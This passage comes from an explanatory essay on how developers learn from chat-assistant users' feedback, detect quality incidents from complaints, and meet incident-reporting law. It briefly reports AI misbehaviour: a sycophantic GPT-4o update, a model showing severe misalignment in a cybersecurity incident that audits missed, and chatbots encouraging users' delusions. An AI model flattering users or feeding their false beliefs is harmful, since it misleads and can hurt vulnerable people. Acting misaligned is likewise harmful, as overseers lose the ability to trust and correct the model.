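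The researchers also dropped a category from the earlier work, "Ignore and Continue", in which the user says nothing about an error and carries on. They reasoned that such a message contains no feedback, and that nobody could recognise it without checking the previous answer for errors. This category would include a user who thinks "I should have asked for that" and changes the subject.

The researchers used one model to find about 174,000 examples of feedback in a million conversations, then fine-tuned another, the small Mistral 7B, on the answers that users had liked. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the fine-tuned model to the original 78% of the time. But when they trained on the same number of random answers instead, the figure was still 75%. Mistral 7B had not been trained for conversation before, so most of the gain came from seeing any conversations at all. Training on the answers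 that users had disliked as well, using KTO, raised the 78% to 79%.

### Whether this feedback improves a model

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the opening request in 109 conversations, and found that more than half of these messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. This doesn't mean that most users are dissatisfied, because those who got what they wanted had probably already left. Also, about two-thirds of the conversations came from LMSYS, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback in those.

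Their automatic detector missed nearly two-thirds of this feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. It did much better on short extracts than on whole conversations. The feedback it missed may again be the politest, because "That's wrong" is easier to recognise than a question about something the last answer left out.

The researchers then tested whether the content of negative feedback could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 requests, and fine-tuned two older models on them. Some models learned from new answers to randomly chosen requests. Others learned from new answers to requests that had led to negative feedback, which GPT-4o-mini wrote either from the request alone or with the user's feedback in view. The researchers also tried KTO, using the original answers and whether users had liked them. MT-Bench, on which they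 tested the models, consists of 80 short questions. WildBench has longer and more detailed requests from real users. With training data from WildChat, the scores were:

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 26.0 | 3.1 | −19.0 |
| KTO on the original answers | 6.2 | 24.3 | 5.1 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.2 | 28.7 | 6.0 | 56.2 |
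| New answers to criticised requests | 6.4 | 28.0 | 5.8 | 51.7 |
| New answers that used the feedback | 6.9 | 23.4 | 6.3 | 31.8 |

Training on the feedback produced the best scores on the short questions, but clearly worse scores than ignoring the feedback on the detailed requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that this training teaches a model to guess at wishes the user hasn't expressed, which makes its answers worse when a request already states everything the user wants.

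Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the feedback is more useful than such results suggest, and that the usual way of judging answers hides this. They selected 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations, all of which would apply to anyone who made the same request. They asked two models to improve the criticised answers, with and without seeing the feedback. The large model (Gemini 3 Flash) fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. The small one (Qwen3-8B) fixed it in 53% of cases with the feedback and 26% without it.

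Yet when an AI judge compared the large model's two versions, it preferred the one written without feedback 55% of the time and the one with feedback 33% of the time. The judge often chose the version without feedback even when only the other had fixed the problem. The researchers found that feedback led to more substantive changes, while without it the models made more stylistic ones, which the judge seemed to favour. A developer who relied on this judge to decide whether feedback was worth using could wrongly conclude that it wasn't.

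The figures for real conversations are not very reliable, however, because the AI model that judged whether each answer was fixed agreed with a human reader only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.24). Feedback also helped both models on answers with planted errors, where agreement was much higher (a kappa of 0.81). The comparison somewhat favours feedback, because an answer counted as fixed if it followed the feedback, and only one version was given the feedback.

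The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a model can repair an answer after reading the user's complaint, and found that it usually can. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but did not train any models. Liu and colleagues trained models, but did not first remove feedback that reflected only one user's wishes. A model can learn the wrong lesson from a good correction if the correction depended on something only that user knew.

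Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared different kinds of feedback in their tests with planted errors. Telling the large model how to fix an error raised its success rate by about 9 percentage points, pointing out the problem raised it by about 6, and saying only that the answer was wrong raised it by about 3. For the small model, the gains were about 32, 17 and 10 points. A thumbs-down resembles the weakest kind, so a question from the tenant about renewal could be more useful than a rating, provided the developer recognises it as feedback.

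### An apology and a second attempt

Suppose the tenant returns to the chat and types, "Sorry, I should have said. Please summarise it again and include how I can end the lease." This time the summary contains the renewal clause, and she thanks the assistant and leaves. The developer now has a failed answer that she didn't criticise and a successful one that she thanked the assistant for.

The simplest approach is to train only on the second exchange, as an example of a good answer to a good request. This teaches the model to include the renewal clause when someone asks how to end a lease, which it could evidently do already, but not what to do when the next tenant just asks for a summary. If the developer also counts the unrated summary as acceptable, training will encourage the model to leave the clause out again.

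The developer can instead pair the original request with both summaries and mark the later one as better. The model then learns to include the renewal clause when asked to summarize a lease, even if the user doesn't mention it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that rephrased requests could supply pairs like this, although they did not use them. The pair is valid no matter whose fault the failure was, and even if the assistant included the clause by chance, because the model only has to learn which summary suits the original request better.

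Pairing is unfair when the new request contains information that the assistant could not have had. If the tenant had pasted in her old lease and asked for a comparison, no assistant could have produced it from her original request, so training on the pair would teach the model to make things up. Similarly, training on the pair from the user who wanted a vegan pasta recipe but hadn't said so would teach the model to give vegan recipes to people who don't want them.

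A fair test is whether a competent person could reasonably have produced the later answer from only the original request and the documents that came with it. The renewal clause passes this test. In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model apply a similar test to pick out feedback relevant to all users, and a human reader agreed with 86% of the decisions checked.

If a request fails the test, the developer could pair it with a clarifying question instead, such as "Do you have any dietary restrictions?" But a model that learned to ask before every recipe would be tiresome, so this is probably best kept for cases where a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

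Liu and colleagues' results suggest that unfair pairs are common. They had a reward model compare two sets of GPT-4o-mini answers, one written with the user's feedback and one written from the original request alone. For WildChat, the reward model preferred the feedback-based answer 9% of the time when given only the original request, and 44% of the time when also given the feedback. The answers were the same both times, so a preference for polished style can't explain the increase. Many of the feedback-based answers apparently responded to wishes that users hadn't expressed in the original request.

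The later answer also often doesn't fit the original request. If the tenant had followed up with only "Does the lease renew automatically?", the reply would have been a sentence or two, not a summary. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* avoids this by having a model rewrite the original answer using the user's next message. Training then favours the rewrite over the original. The method also gives the model a short description of each user's preferences, drawn from earlier conversations, so it can learn, for example, to suggest vegan recipes only to people who seem to want them.

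In tests on real users' later requests, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 52% of the time, up from 33% before training. When the rewrites ignored what the user had said, the figure was 46%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the feedback. Using the feedback added the other six points, but it made almost no difference on a standard test without individual users.

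However, this method could easily miss the tenant. It uses only messages that another model classifies as a new attempt with feedback. That model receives the user's two requests but not the answer between them, and it is instructed to treat a substantially different version of the request as a new task. If a self-blaming user starts again with a much longer and more careful request, the model may therefore classify it as a new task.

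The method also filters out poor training pairs. It drops pairs in which the original answer was short, because vague requests tend to get short answers. It also drops pairs in which the rewrite scored far higher than the original, because this often happens when a request can mean several things. In the experiments, the gain on real users' requests was 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 without it. But users are most likely to blame themselves when their requests are vague, so the filter may remove many of the AI failures that users blame on themselves.

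### Learning without sorting the messages

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid having to decide which messages are feedback. Their method asks how the model would have answered if it had known what the user was going to say next. It shows the model the original request together with the user's next message, and calculates how likely the model would then have been to write each word, or part of a word, of its original answer:

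change for a word = log (probability given the next message ÷ probability without it)

Training makes words with a positive change more likely and words with a negative change less likely. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that the answer should have been one word. If the model had been given this complaint in advance, it would have been less likely to add "water is wet", so training makes those words less likely.

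The method doesn't require a complaint. If the tenant apologises and asks for the renewal terms, her message still changes what the model would have written, and it hardly matters who she thinks was at fault. The model Qwen3-8B improved slightly after training on 14,000 conversations that contained feedback. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3 to 51.9. Training on randomly chosen conversations raised that score to 50.7 but lowered the score on hard problems, mostly mathematics and coding, from 14.0 to 13.4.

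Omissions are probably harder for this method than visible errors. In the experiments, training adjusted only the probabilities of words in the original answer, which do not include the missing clause. The model could learn that it should not have ended the summary where it did, or moved on from the deposit to repairs, but nothing would directly raise the probability of the words "renews automatically". The method also has no test for unfair corrections. If a user asked for a vegan version of a recipe, training would discourage the cheese in the original, although the wishes of different users might partly cancel out over many conversations.

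The method also needs the user to send another message about the answer. When a user asked for an email and then typed "What is 27*4?", the changes were close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues present this as a strength, because unrelated messages do little harm. They also noticed that a change of subject sometimes made the original answer slightly more likely, as if the user had mildly approved of it. A user who blames herself for a bad answer and moves on could therefore make the model a little more likely to repeat it.

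## Detecting incidents from what users report

A developer can gather feedback for months before it trains the next model, but it needs to notice an incident within days. Suppose an update makes an assistant misread 20% more requests than the week before. The developer has only users' complaints to detect this from, and most of them have nothing to do with the update. Many of the users whose requests it misread have blamed themselves and said nothing.

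### From complaints to an investigation

To find the incident, the developer has to collect the complaints, work out what each one is about, group those that may share a cause, and decide when a group is large enough to investigate. The team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, did this in October 2025. Users had been complaining publicly that Codex had become worse around the launch of a new model in September, but the team saw no sign of a problem in its own use or in its main product statistics.

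*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team began by improving Codex's feedback command. Users could now mark an answer as a bug, a good result, a bad result or something else, and add a comment. Engineers could trace each report to the exact hardware that had run the model, and were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day.

Sorting complaints is hard because a complaint can be wrong about the details and still point to a real fault. Many users said that Codex had become slow. The team measured response times and found that they had improved, but when engineers read some of the reported sessions, they saw the model retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits.

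Grouping complaints is difficult too, since similar ones can have different causes. The team found several small faults behind the decline but no single large one. The faults included slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug, affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions, that made the model switch languages mid-answer. Users had also been connecting more outside tools to Codex, and simpler setups did better in the team's tests, so users' own setups may have caused some of the trouble.

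A large number of complaints does not reveal a cause. In a poll reported in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026), over 60% of more than 1,200 respondents said that Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. Dissatisfied people may have been more likely to respond, and Google couldn't tell from the result what had broken, if anything had.

### How large a rise has to be

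Complaints go up and down by chance, so a developer needs a threshold above which it investigates. If users report failures independently of one another, a weekly count that averages R will typically vary by about √R, its standard deviation. When failures rise by a proportion g, the expected rise in reports, measured in standard deviations, is:

g × √R

Failures that users seldom report have a small R, so the same rise is harder to detect. The table applies the formula to the invented figures for garbled output and misread requests, treating them as one week's totals. The alarm sounds when a weekly count is three standard deviations above its average.

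| | Garbled output | Misread request |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reports per week | 410 | 111 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 10.5 |
| Extra reports when failures rise by 20% | 82 | 22 |
| The rise in standard deviations | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Chance that the alarm sounds in a given week | 83% | 21% |

Each kind of failure has risen from 10,000 a week to 12,000, but the alarm will usually catch only the rise in garbled output. The developer can detect smaller changes by adding up reports over a longer period. The rise in garbled output then reaches three standard deviations after about four days, and the rise in misread requests after two weeks, by which time the update has caused about 4,000 extra misread requests.

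In this example, self-blame is enough to keep the alarm from going off. If users who blamed themselves reported misread requests as often as those who blamed the assistant, the developer would receive 300 reports a week, and the rise would be 3.5 standard deviations. If self-blame halved the chance of a report, which is closer to what the survey of self-service customers suggests, the rise would be 2.8 standard deviations, just short of the threshold.

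A fixed cut-off has a similar flaw. Users file about one report for every 24 garbled outputs and one for every 90 misread requests. A developer that investigates any new fault after 50 reports would therefore start after roughly 1,200 garbled outputs, but only after roughly 4,500 misread requests.

Lowering the threshold would catch more incidents but produce many more false alarms. A developer that tracks 200 kinds of failure can expect about one false alarm a month with a three-deviation threshold, and four or five a week with a two-deviation threshold. The actual number of complaints also varies more than the formula predicts, because a news story or a popular post can prompt many people to complain at once. If the usual variation were twice as large, the alarm would normally miss both rises in the table.

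### Reports closed as user error

A developer's staff discard some reports while sorting them, because they decide that the user was at fault. Like the tenant rereading her own words, they can read the request but can't see why the model answered as it did. Rootly, which sells incident management software, describes the difficulty on its blog. A user who says that the answers have got worse may have left out some context, or her new task may need a different prompt.

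When Codex users said that their limits were running out too fast, OpenAI found that its systems for preventing fraud and abuse had wrongly restricted some of their accounts. Complaints about usage limits are easy to dismiss because the obvious explanation is that the users had used the product more.

Suppose staff wrongly close 60% of the reports of misread requests and 10% of the reports of garbled output as user error. About 44 reports of misread requests and 369 of garbled output would remain each week, and each remaining report of a misread request would represent 225 failures. A 20% rise in misread requests would increase the weekly count of those reports by only 1.3 standard deviations, and the developer would need five weeks of reports for the increase to reach three standard deviations.

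Medical device makers are also tempted to blame the user, and the consequences are worse. The international usability standard for these devices, IEC 62366-1, therefore uses the term "use error" instead of "user error". A use error is something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. A nurse who sets a pump to ten times the right dose has made a use error whether she was careless or the decimal point was hard to see. US rules on reporting deaths and injuries still use "user error", but they list it among the ways a device can contribute to harm, so a manufacturer can't leave a death unreported just because the user made a mistake.

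Developers of assistants could have staff record what went wrong ("the summary left out the renewal clause") and leave the cause blank until someone has investigated. They could also keep counting the reports that staff close as user error. If these reports rise sharply right after an update, the update is probably the cause.

Keeping every report also makes incidents harder to detect, because some users really are at fault. If staff wrongly counted another 100 reports a week as misread requests, when no assistant could have done what the users asked, a 20% rise in real misread requests would amount to 1.5 standard deviations instead of 2.1. That is almost as bad as wrongly closing 60% of the genuine reports, so careful sorting is worth the effort.

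### Fear of blame in hospitals and air traffic control

Even people whose job includes reporting failures often don't report them. US government inspectors estimated in 2012 that hospitals' incident reporting systems had missed 86% of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that health workers typically left about 94% of harmful drug reactions unreported.

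Fear of blame is only one possible reason for not reporting. The hospital inspectors found that staff most often failed to report an event because they had not seen it as something to report. Danish air traffic control provides better evidence that fear matters. Controllers there used to file about 15 reports a year. In 2001 a new law protected them from punishment if they reported their own mistakes, and kept their names confidential. They filed more than 900 reports in the first year of the new system. The law also made it an offence not to report, so protection from blame can't explain the whole increase.

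A user who reports a bad answer risks a little embarrassment but no punishment, so reassuring her that she is not to blame would probably raise reporting much less than it did in Denmark.

### What Anthropic's tests missed in 2025

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of incidents that users noticed before its own tests detected them. In August and early September 2025, three faults made its Claude models give worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the largest fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when it began on 5 August. A routine change on 29 August to how the company spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third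 sometimes excluded the most likely next word from a model's choices.

Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

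Anthropic's tests had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users' complaints were also confusing, since each fault produced different symptoms on different systems. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change. The company's privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not sent as feedback. If a user blamed herself and sent nothing, the engineers would therefore have had neither her complaint nor the conversation they needed to find the cause.

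The fault that sent requests to the wrong servers was also "sticky", so a user who got one bad answer was likely to get more from the same server, while other people might have had no trouble. By Norman's reasoning, an affected user could easily have suspected her own prompts, although there is no evidence in Anthropic's account that users did so.

### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Some also said their usage limits were running out too fast. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problems to three changes in the product.

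On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long delays had made the program seem frozen. When users complained about the results, the company added notices explaining how to raise the setting. Most people kept the new default, and Anthropic reversed the change after more complaints. The notices may have helped some users, but they also gave people another reason to blame themselves if they hadn't raised the setting.

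On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to make old sessions cheaper to resume. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude was supposed to discard its earlier reasoning once. Instead, it kept discarding its reasoning at every turn, so it worked with less and less memory of why it had made its choices. Anthropic believes this bug also drained people's usage limits, because the system had to reprocess text that it would normally have stored. A developer that sorted complaints by symptom would have put forgetfulness and shrinking limits in different groups, although they had the same cause.

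The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left and resumed, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. The third change, an instruction to keep answers short, had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop in performance on one test only when it ran a broader set.

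The table gives the time from the start of each fault to its first fix or reversal, including the time spent looking for the cause.

| Fault | Began | First fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Likely words overlooked | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 |
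| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning discarded | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

By comparison, OpenAI recognised the problem with its sycophantic GPT-4o update within two days of finishing the release. Anthropic's faults each affected only some users, on different dates, so they looked like random, isolated problems.

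It is unclear whether self-blame delayed any of these discoveries. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) says users "assumed the problem was their own", but many of those who spoke publicly blamed the company. In Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), a senior director at chip maker AMD says Claude can no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". Fortune (2026) reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions and some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. People who doubt themselves are unlikely to post such complaints, so we can't tell from these complaints how many others kept quiet.

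User reports mattered, however. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes one user who audited 6,852 files from past sessions and came close to identifying the causes Anthropic later confirmed. Anthropic says that people who used its feedback command or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible. With fewer such reports, the fixes would probably have taken longer.

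### Harms people may be ashamed to report

Shame may keep users from reporting some harms. It was a prominent theme among the people in Data & Society's *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* Someone who confides in a chatbot because it feels safer than a person may not want to send that conversation to the developer's staff, however bad the advice was.

Delusional spirals are an extreme case, in which a chatbot encourages a user's false beliefs over a long exchange, for instance that she has made a great scientific discovery. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through one. They quote comments such as "Stupid" and "I was just wrong", which sound like self-blame. But shame is not among the study's main themes, and the published findings don't cover whether anyone told the developer.

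Blaming the chatbot doesn't necessarily lead to a report either. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) quotes a participant who told a chatbot "that is your fault" but excused it in the same message because it might not have known that it was lying. The participant was talking to the chatbot as if to a friend after a quarrel, and someone who treats a chatbot that way may not think to complain to its developer.

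Some people can't report the harm because they don't recognise it. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts collected by a support group, 95 from people who said they had been harmed and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. About 22% of the first-hand accounts described a loss of insight, meaning the person could not see that something was wrong, compared with 60% of the second-hand accounts. The difference may be because affected people overlooked their own loss of insight, or because relatives wrote in about the more serious cases.

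We can't tell from these accounts how common the harm is, because they came from people who chose to report it. They do show that a thumbs-down button would miss many useful witnesses, such as relatives and friends, because only the person in the chat can press it. A developer that wants to hear from these witnesses needs a form they can find without opening the conversation.

Researchers quoted by Stanford (2026) want new standards for flagging sensitive conversations and clear rules on how to respond when a user shows signs of self-harm or violence. Flagging could reach people who would never complain, but software would have to examine some of the most private things people type.

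### Finding failures without a complaint

Developers of ordinary software have long collected reports of some failures automatically. When a program crashes or freezes, Microsoft's Windows Error Reporting gathers technical details and, if the user agrees, sends them to Microsoft, where software groups the reports that probably share a cause. The user doesn't have to decide whose fault the crash was. Developers of AI assistants can do something similar when the output is visibly broken. After the faults of 2025, Anthropic added automatic tests for unexpected characters.

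Crash reports would not have helped Norman's secretaries, whose computer was working as designed, and such reports can't detect when an AI misreads a request. Collecting crash data also puts users' privacy at risk, since the data can include pieces of whatever they were working on.

Statistics on how people use the product are less intrusive. The Codex team built models that predicted from hour to hour whether users would keep using the product, based on details such as the hardware, the software version and the time of day. The models and direct tests pointed to the older hardware, which the team then removed. But such statistics can miss faults that users blame on themselves, since those users seem more likely to stay.

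Reviewers can also judge a random sample of conversations. This method doesn't depend on users complaining, but the sample has to be large. If 1% of conversations contain a misread request, reviewers would have to read about 22,500 a week to detect a 20% rise in that rate at three standard deviations. Audits before release can't replace this work. Anthropic, for instance, admits that its own audits gave no warning of the severe misalignment that Claude Mythos 5 showed in a cybersecurity incident.

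An AI reviewer can read far more conversations. The one in the earlier example, which caught 80% of misread requests and wrongly flagged 2% of sound conversations, would normally flag 27,800 conversations a week out of a million. A 20% rise in misread requests would add about 1,560 flags. That is more than nine standard deviations, so the rise would be easy to detect.

But an update can change the reviewer's mistakes as well as the assistant's. If a new writing style made the reviewer wrongly flag 2.2% of sound conversations instead of 2%, there would be about 1,980 more flags with no extra failures. People would have to check a sample of the new flags before declaring an incident. AI reviewers are also poor at noticing omissions, such as the tenant's missing clause. This method also intrudes most on privacy, because software reads everyone's conversations.

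Developers can also look at what people write in public. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and the model classed 575,000 of them as about harm from AI. Posts about grief at losing a chatbot companion jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and the researchers say such effects were visible within days.

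The researchers checked 50 of the posts that the model had kept and found that 15 were not about AI harm. They also checked 50 that it had rejected and found one that was about AI harm. One in 50 is a low error rate, but the model rejected about nine posts for every one it kept, so it could have missed up to 100,000 relevant posts. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single post.

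Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that they can detect a harm from public posts only if someone chooses to disclose it, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

### What the law requires

Several laws now require AI developers to report incidents, but only severe ones. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants, to tell the authorities about any serious incident. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them.

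The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for the disruption of critical infrastructure.

A general chat assistant is not usually a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, but Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

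California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a catastrophe, or a death or injury that results from losing control of a model or from the theft of its weights (the numbers that make the model work). They would not normally include a user's delusional spiral, and the tenant's lease falls outside all of these rules, however many other people lose money in the same way.

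The deadlines therefore begin only when somebody knows about the incident. If staff close the first reports of a serious harm as user error, the developer may not realise for months that it has anything to report. Article 72 of the AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their use. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify critical incidents but lets them choose the method. It also requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, so someone who recognises a critical incident can report it without going through the developer.
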